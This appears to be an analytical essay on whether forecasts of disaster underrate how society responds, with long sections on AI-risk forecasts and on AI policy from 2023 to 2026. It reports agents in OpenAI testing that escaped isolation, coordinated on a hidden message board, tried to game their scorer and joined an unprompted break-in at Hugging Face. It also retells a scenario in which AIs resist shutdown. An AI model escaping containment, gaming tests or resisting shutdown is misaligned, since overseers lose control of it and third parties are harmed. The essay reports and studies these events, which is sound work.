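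The 5% also depends on how they treated the undecided cases. If all of those proved to be false alarms, the share would be over a third. One of them, the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, now looks much more like a false alarm, because a review that the World Health Organization commissioned found no such link in 2024.

Counting only cases where regulators acted makes sense for a study of regulation, but it leaves out some of the best evidence about forecasts. A study once linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. No government acted, people went on drinking coffee, and later research did not support the link. This is an unusually clear false alarm, because nobody can say that a response prevented the harm. Hansen and Tickner also left out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, since health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link,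 but some parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children.

A danger can also be real but smaller than people feared. An American government research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had harmed some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. Most forests were not known to have suffered. Hansen and Tickner rightly classed the danger as real, though critics had called it a false alarm. Anyone who had predicted dying forests across the whole country would still have been too pessimistic.

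The review therefore gives some reason to doubt that the dangers behind famous warnings were mostly imaginary, but it does not cover what forecasters expected people to do.

### Past climate projections

Climate projections make it easier to separate errors about a danger from errors about what people will do. A projection combines an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a calculation of how much warming those emissions will cause, and scientists can check the two separately.

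*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 onwards with the warming that followed, up to 2017. Ten matched it within the margin of error. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

To allow for mistaken assumptions about emissions, the researchers then compared each model with the real climate on how much warming a given amount of forcing produced. Forcing is the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other pollutants cause. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. Two of the other three overestimated the climate's sensitivity, and one underestimated it. The physics was mostly right, and several projections had missed because of wrong assumptions about emissions.

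Four of the 17 projections were too warm and three were too cool, which is no sign of general pessimism. But the projections were not all independent, and some were never meant as predictions. Three came from a single 1988 study by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, who included one scenario with deliberately high emissions and one with deliberately low emissions. The scenario he thought most plausible was still too warm, largely because methane, CFCs and similar gases grew more slowly than it assumed. His error looks a little like sleepwalk bias, since governments had meanwhile restricted CFCs, but they did so to protect the ozone layer rather than to limit warming.

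Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers can't be expected to predict emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. Modellers usually offer several scenarios instead. This is sensible, but it leaves readers to decide which scenario is likely, and many have judged this badly.

### The scenario that became "business as usual"

In the 2010s the highest of the main climate scenarios was RCP8.5, named after the extra heating it projects for 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its designers intended it as the high end of what might happen without climate policy. Many later studies called it "business as usual", which readers naturally took to mean the expected future.

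In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as the likely outcome. RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100 and requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters thought that the policies then in place pointed to about 3°C. Scientists may have good reasons to study the extreme case, since its effects are easier to detect in a model. But presenting it as likely leaves out the response people have already made and much of the one still to come.

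Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%. That is a fair reason to use the scenario for the next decade or two, but much weaker support for its last decades, when most of the extra coal would have to burn.

### How far governments have responded

Each year UNEP, the UN's environment agency, estimates how much warming climate policies would lead to. The table gives warming by 2100 above pre-industrial temperatures. The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the third from Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*, a news report on the October 2026 edition.

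| Year of estimate | Under current policies | If countries meet their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the fall between 2024 and 2025. Estimates from Climate Action Tracker, a separate research group, have changed even less. Its estimate for current policies is 2.7°C, up from 2.6°C a year earlier and the same as in 2021 (Beament, 2026, *World goes over climate cliff*).

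People have nevertheless responded. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), global emissions grew 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown 0.8% a year since. At the old rate, emissions in 2025 would have been roughly 63 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces UNEP's summary, adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago. Some of this change is ordinary commerce, since solar panels became cheap, but subsidies helped lower their price.

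The response has also been far too small to meet the goals governments set themselves. To stay on UNEP's path to less than 2°C, the world would have to cut emissions by 24% between 2025 and 2035. The latest pledges would cut them by 11% to 15% if countries kept them in full. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid overshooting 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C.

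A forecaster who extended the old growth rate in 2015 would have been too pessimistic, while one who assumed governments would keep the promises they made when adopting the Paris Agreement that December would have been too optimistic. The same forecaster could have made both mistakes, by underestimating solar power and overestimating what governments would do.

### Models in which people foresee everything

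Schubert's economist friend, who expected drastic measures against COVID-19, remarked in the same discussion that economists often make the opposite mistake. In many of their models, people know what is coming (perfect foresight), or at least know the true odds (rational expectations), and plan accordingly.

Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of exhaustible resources is a classic example of how people can respond to a shortage before it arrives. Suppose the owner of an oil well can make $50 profit on a barrel today and put the money in the bank at 5% interest. If the owner expects a profit of more than $52.50 next year, it pays to leave the oil in the ground. When other owners do the same, less oil reaches the market and today's price rises. Drivers start to use less fuel and inventors look for substitutes, decades before the oil is gone. In the theory, the price rises gradually and supply never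 suddenly runs out.

Real people are less far-sighted. Someone with perfect foresight would buy flood insurance according to the odds of a flood, which a single flood usually changes very little. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans buy more flood insurance just after a flood, and that the increase fades over about nine years. The strong, short-lived reaction to COVID-19 followed much the same pattern.

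Perfect foresight is a reasonable assumption when modelling a tax rise that a government announces a year ahead, but in a disaster forecast it largely determines the result. If everyone sees a flood coming and plans for it sensibly, the flood does serious harm only where protection would have cost too much or where each person left that protection to others. Forecasts based on models that assume perfect foresight will therefore tend to show anti-sleepwalk bias.

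A sample of old forecasts would therefore have to record who made each one and how, because the errors of ecologists who underestimate how much people respond to danger could cancel out those of economists who overestimate it.

### Adjusting for the kind of danger

The evidence supports raising or lowering the assumed chance that people will respond, depending on the kind of danger, but not taking a fixed percentage off every forecast of disaster. The table shows how a reader might treat a forecast that assumes people will do little.

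| Kind of danger | Examples | What people did | Treatment of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to see, and people who act protect themselves | Y2K, COVID-19 in spring 2020 | Responded strongly, sometimes late | Lower it substantially |
| Shared by everyone, but a few producers can switch cheaply | Ozone depletion | Responded strongly after some years | Lower it, allowing for delay |
| Slow, and costly to prevent | Climate change, northern cod | Responded too little | Lower it slightly |
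| Rare, with the cost falling on officials now | Derna, Armero | Did little until too late | Leave it alone |

A forecast that assumes a prompt and full response needs the opposite treatment, most of all in the bottom two rows.

These adjustments should be cautious, because each row of the table rests on one or two cases, included only because they are well known. Even three successes out of three would be weak evidence, since people with only a 37% chance of averting each danger would still avert all three about one time in twenty.

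## What forecasts of AI catastrophe assume about society

It is often hard to tell how much a forecast of AI catastrophe assumes society will respond to the danger. Many writers on AI risk describe future scenarios or list technical problems and mention governments and the public only in passing, so critics and defenders can read the same text and disagree about whether it assumes society will fail to respond.

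### An "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch, made this criticism in the most detail in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), where he argued that many stories of AI catastrophe assume an "inattentive humanity" that notices the danger too late or does little about it. Barnett acknowledged that Schubert had described the same tendency in 2016.

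Barnett expected AI systems to improve gradually and noticeably over years, which would give people time to study how each generation fails. He thought people plan ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He concluded that governments would regulate AI even without a special push from people already worried about it, and would tighten the rules as AI grew more powerful. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful AI systems.

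This argument depends heavily on progress being gradual. In a 2011 debate Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team finds a few key insights and its program then improves itself to enormous ability within weeks or hours. Nobody would respond, because nobody outside the basement could see anything. A forecaster who expects this may be wrong about the technology but isn't underrating people. Barnett thought the basement scenario, taken literally, now looked very unlikely. Still, years of visible progress could end in a sudden leap, and Yudkowsky has argued that even visible progress would not convince everyone that it was time to act.

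Barnett pointed to the burst of activity in 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety and a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless. One observer guessed that in 2018 he would have put the chance of a federal response this good at about 1%. Schubert replied that anyone so surprised must have had seriously wrong models.

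Suppose someone in 2018 thought there was a 90% chance that society would ignore AI risk and a 10% chance that it would pay attention. Suppose they also thought such a response had a 1% chance of happening if society ignored the risk and a 20% chance if it paid attention. After the response, the two possibilities have weights of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so this person should now be about 69% sure that society pays attention. But attention is easier to get than effective action. One reader warned Barnett that a Republican president might undo much of the order, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

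Another reader, Ulrik Horn, suggested in the comments on Barnett's post that politicians had acted partly because of years of work by organisations worried about AI. If so, the response did not come "by default" and might fade if those organisations stopped their work.

A commenter called JWS gave a clearer example of leaving society out. Two well-known models estimate when AI will become extremely powerful from trends such as the growth of computing power, and neither allows for the public or governments slowing it down. JWS wanted anyone publishing such a model to say so "in glowing neon letters". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, few of which considered politics, infrastructure or how people might act. This supports the complaint that society is missing, but it doesn't necessarily show that the papers' conclusions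 are too gloomy, since a paper about how AI could escape control may be meant only as a warning.

Barnett conceded that governments could act vigorously and still barely reduce the chance of extinction. The rules might be badly designed, or the technical problem might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, though he saw no strong evidence for that. He mentioned a 1998 American copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even when the copying was legal, and which some people blame for discouraging research on cryptography. His argument therefore mainly supports a higher estimate of the chance that governments respond, not of the chance that their response works.

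### Incidents that everyone forgets

Barnett's main example of an inattentive humanity was *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022), in which Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, imagined how society might change if AI transformed the world around 2036. In his story, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people after its release at Dubai airport. Governments pass no major laws, and after a week people have forgotten the attack. Later, an AI assistant tries to build a cult to free it from its data centre, and a medical AI resists being turned off so strongly that people have to destroy the building. Many more strange incidents follow, and the public forgets them as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s".

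Schubert objected that people understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them fear that far worse ones are coming. He argued that harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island gives him some support. It killed nobody directly, but American regulators overhauled their safety rules afterwards.

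Schubert also thought Hobbhahn overrated companies' economic power relative to governments, and he doubted that governments' efforts would be as misdirected as in the story. He noted that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about all of these fairly separate questions. If a forecaster's errors were random, some would probably be too optimistic, so pessimism on every question suggests a general tendency to be pessimistic.

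In Hobbhahn's story, however, the public does respond to AI. Voters demand regulation of AI companies, as they did of banks after 2008, and governments pass laws that "basically achieve nothing". Officials are overwhelmed by scams and lawsuits, and AI safety becomes part of the culture wars. Several of these failures resemble what happened before Hurricane Katrina and during the collapse of Canada's cod fishery. The forgotten pathogen is the least believable part of the story, but removing it would not make the ending much safer. Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details and left the ending open, so the story is also a weak example of a forecast of doom.

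### A technology that people absorb slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to cope for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed life at a pace that people could manage. Inventing a method, turning it into products and spreading those products through the economy take different amounts of time. American factories needed about 40 years to make full use of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

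Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and regulators to want an AI system to prove itself on minor tasks before it gets power over important ones, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more people to have jobs supervising AI. A system that wanted to seize power would have to get through all this without revealing its aim. For the remaining danger, they recommend resilience, meaning preparations that help society withstand and recover from unforeseen harm.

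Barnett expects governments to react to an alarming technology, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on the ordinary caution people already exercise. In the two-branch formula, this caution lowers the risk even in the branch where nobody does anything new. A pessimist who leaves it out is assuming that people will drop their existing precautions.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) include falls in smoking and in the number of pedestrians hit by cars among their examples of how societies adapt to new technology. Both declines took decades and came after a great many deaths. Societies can learn from a series of harms if they survive each one, but pessimists fear that they would not survive the worst AI failure.

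The argument from slow adoption also has a gap, because a company can use its own AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust it. A dangerous system could therefore develop before most of the economy has adopted its predecessors. In *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, the writer suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

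In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers had warmed to the essay's view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, because that view does not depend on AI ceasing to improve. Companies and governments handing AI important decisions without a long trial would be better evidence against it than a more capable model.

### Can pessimism rest on the problem alone?

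Some pessimists reply that they never assumed people would ignore the danger. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published ten reasons for expecting advanced AI to ruin humanity. Schubert pointed out that nine were about AI and only one, discussed briefly, was about society. He thought this focus made the list a good warning but a poor prediction. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, thought MIRI's case was almost more about sociology than about computers, since it assumed that people would react too late and fail to cooperate.

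Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, answered that his argument needed only weak claims about society. One was that if fifty large companies could all use dangerous AI, at least one would. This is plausible even if each company is careful. If each independently has a 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But society partly determines how many companies can use it. If governments limited the technology to five companies and cut each one's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one uses it would fall to about 5%. The weak claim already assumes that governments have not done this.

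Bensinger also claimed that humanity doesn't reliably match its efforts to the size of a problem. He thought people might panic and ban some kinds of AI, and guessed that this might delay superintelligence by five years, or by twenty if it went amazingly well. But if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrived in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect a catastrophe, because someone would still have to solve the same technical problem. This isn't sleepwalk bias, because he expected a real response that would achieve little.

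Schubert replied that if the outcome depends on society's response, and nobody knows what that will be, nobody should be very sure of doom. If catastrophe is certain without a response, a forecaster who puts the risk at 90% must think that a response is either very unlikely or unlikely to work. For example, the risk is 90% if there is a 10% chance of a fully effective response, or a 50% chance of a response that would still leave the risk at 80%. Bensinger agreed that there was a tension, and said that uncertainty about society was one of the largest reasons he still had hope.

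He thought a sufficient response very unlikely because it would have to go far beyond anything civilisation has done before. In a discussion that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky similarly complained that optimists imagine a world that handled COVID-19 much better than ours did. But in early 2020 a well-informed forecaster could also have argued that Western governments would not tell whole populations to stay at home, since they had never done so. COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that societies will prepare wisely, and an equally good reason not to rule out a response just because it is unprecedented.

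Bensinger also argued that a society able to handle AI would have started work early and left itself plenty of time. A society with foresight would do that, but one that starts late may still do a lot. Britain's government did almost nothing about Covid in February 2020, then closed most of the country in March. However, staying at home works within weeks and didn't have to be invented. A late reaction is much less useful if the remedy takes decades of research.

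Some pessimists acknowledge that fear of AI could go too far. In a comment reproduced in the 2023 blog post *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bensinger accepts that society might overreact and never build advanced AI, but considers this much less of a risk than doing too little.

### Forecasts that include a response

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made society's response an explicit step in his 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

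| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| People fail to correct this, and humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
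| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In the fifth step, he gave people a 60% chance of regaining control even after a trillion-dollar disaster. Raising that chance to 80% would halve the total to about 2.6%. If people had no chance of regaining control, the total would be about 13%.

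Society also affects the earlier steps, because a strict law could reduce the incentive to use unsafe systems or prevent the trillion-dollar damage. Carlsmith's estimates for those steps presumably include some of this effect, but a reader can't tell how much. Lowering the final estimate further to account for regulation would probably count some of that effect twice.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, depicts a lot of public alarm. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. A whistleblower then reveals that a leading company's most advanced system appears to be misaligned. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and the government joins a committee that oversees the company.

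The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee narrowly decides to keep using the system because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it narrowly decides to slow down, and people keep control of AI. In both, the public is paying attention but learns late because the company keeps its best systems secret, and rivalry makes it hard to stop. Secrecy and rivalry correspond to two of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking, poor visibility and conflict. The scenario does account for how people respond, though governments might look inside the company sooner than it assumes.

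*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, makes a conditional forecast in its title and urges governments everywhere to agree not to build superintelligence. On this view, a country could pass strict safety rules, fund research and inspect its companies, and everyone would still die if a company elsewhere built superintelligence. The charge of sleepwalk bias could apply to this claim only once someone adds an estimate of how likely people are to build it.

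In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why people who acknowledge the danger build AI anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, so even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares think that some people build AI for money or because a rival would otherwise build it first, but that many have grown used to extreme risk or don't deeply believe what they say about it.

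This weakens Barnett's premise that people heed experts, because here the experts are not acting on their own warnings. It is weaker evidence about how governments will respond. Builders don't usually close their own dangerous bridges, and a government that closes one gives up much less than the company that built it.

### Why forecasters disagree

If critics are right about sleepwalk bias, people who give low estimates of AI risk should expect society to respond more strongly to danger than people who give high ones do. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

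*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a longer discussion that the institute held in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), an article on the study, concerns the limits of this method.

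One of the best questions they found was whether testers would discover by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one point of the twenty-point gap between the groups. Differences in what the groups expected by 2030, including in AI policy, explained little of the gap. Both groups thought that AI that could outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work would probably exist by 2100. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and thought that predictions of extinction needed very strong evidence, while the worried group found the theoretical arguments more persuasive.

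The institute did not separate the danger from the expected response in each forecast, so its study can't measure how much of the gap comes from faith in society. But that faith is unlikely to account for most of it. If the worried group had assumed that nobody would respond, and the sceptics agreed with them about the danger, the sceptics would have to think that people's response would prevent 99.4% of the catastrophes to get from 20% down to 0.12%. Even if they thought the danger was only a tenth as large, the response would have to prevent 94%. Few people are that confident in governments, so the sceptics almost certainly think the danger itself is much smaller, or much further off.

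The sceptics' long-range forecasts suggest that timing matters. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broad set of bad outcomes over that period, including a large fall in population or in people's well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. These outcomes are much broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But people who gave a 30% chance to outcomes this bad were not assuming that society would deal with every danger from AI it could foresee.

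## How society has responded to AI warnings since 2023

When Barnett argued in 2023 that governments would take AI risk seriously, he had only a few months of events to judge from. There are now three years of events, and whether they support him or the pessimists depends on what counts as a response.

People can respond to a warning by worrying, which polls measure, or by making statements that nobody can enforce, such as declarations and voluntary pledges. Governments can pass binding rules, which penalize companies that don't comply with requirements such as handing over test results. Governments and companies can also limit the building of dangerous systems, for instance by delaying a system's training until tests show that it is safe. Worry makes the other responses more likely but prevents nothing by itself, and a rule that only requires paperwork may prevent very little.

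Since 2023, people have taken notice of the danger from AI, contrary to the expectation that they would ignore it. But the expectation that no government would stop a company from building a dangerous system has been correct so far.

### Statements and one binding rule in 2023

An open letter published in March 2023 and signed by more than 30,000 people asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading company paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain set up an institute to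 test new models, but companies could refuse to take part.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and hand over the results of safety tests. No model known at the time had passed that threshold. The order did not give officials the power to stop a model that did badly on the tests.

Amodei signed the extinction statement but saw little sense in a pause at that time. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His reasoning holds for research, but legislators can write rules before a technology needs them.

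### The retreat

Barnett expected governments to tighten the rules as AI grew more powerful, but the American government loosened them in 2025 even as AI advanced. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The summits that began at Bletchley changed their name from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" in Paris in February 2025, and to "AI Impact" in New Delhi a year later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's science director, recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

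American states moved the other way. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a clause meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. When a similar proposal returned that November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Their letter stressed dangers to children and said little about catastrophe. But a California law passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

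The European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties on "high-risk" AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the Act, "high-risk" mostly describes AI that companies and officials use for sensitive tasks, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. The delay shows that governments give way when industry complains about cost, but it is weak evidence that they are ignoring the danger of losing control of AI.

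By spring 2026 the White House was reconsidering its approach to AI. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) cites reports that officials were considering a body to oversee tests of powerful models before their release. The campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, which issued the statement, credited the change to Mythos, a new Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

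In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies as agents, programs that work through a long task by themselves, and tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Despite this, the agents left each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

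METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the dangers of advanced AI, investigated with OpenAI's help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. They went to great lengths to make their cheating look legitimate, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI later found that its scorer did not make the check that many agents were trying to beat, so this effort did not improve their scores.

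The agents sought access to other computers because it might help them pass a test. That fits the standard argument that AI systems will tend to gather resources whatever their goal. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a system could keep those resources once people noticed.

People inside OpenAI had seen part of the danger coming. In late May one team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know what the other team had seen, and within days the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. One cause of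 this small-scale sleepwalking, as in many predictable surprises, was that parts of the organisation did not share information.

### OpenAI pauses, and California sues

OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed its part in the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

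OpenAI then paused some training and tightened its safeguards, though no government had required it to. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for the newest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI also put stronger barriers between its agents and the internet, and extended its automatic monitoring to all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. The response was more than symbolic, since the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

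The fixes did not fully work. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed that training in late October, this time without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

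On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and points to the reports and safeguards it has produced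 since July.

The court has not yet ruled on any of this. Bonta's case relies on public nuisance and unfair business practice laws that are much older than AI. Such laws let a state punish a company after an incident, but they don't specify what other companies must do before the next one.

The rules for investigating incidents have not caught up either. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI limited them to one week of activity and to what the agents did and why, so they did not judge OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. Airlines, by contrast, do not get to decide which questions crash investigators may ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside researchers to trace such behaviour back to the training that caused it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the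 investigators writes that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

### Calls for a slowdown

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down, should that ever become necessary. They left open when anyone should use those tools. This modest request got further with the companies than the 2023 letter had. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), but spoke of a need to slow down only "at some point in the future". The newsletter The AI Daily Brief took the dispute over the letter as a sign that the world "is not sleepwalking", though the dispute shows this only about the people taking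 part in it.

In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down immediately because, he said, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He wanted every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do. Companies in democracies would then reach an agreement, followed by an attempt at a global one.

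In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objected that the industry should not police itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead does have a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together. That is a good argument for letting someone else set the pace, but it doesn't affect how great the danger is.

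On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

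In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he thinks infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei's September essay had won praise from his rivals, so support seems to have fallen once he asked for rules with legal force.

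Other politicians want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. Rep. Lieu's office has publicised another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. Like Bonta, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is using powers it already had. CBS News reported in October that it has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

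In Britain the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham has indicated that a British law should wait for the international principles, so for now his proposal is only a plan to seek an agreement.

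### Worried voters and data centres

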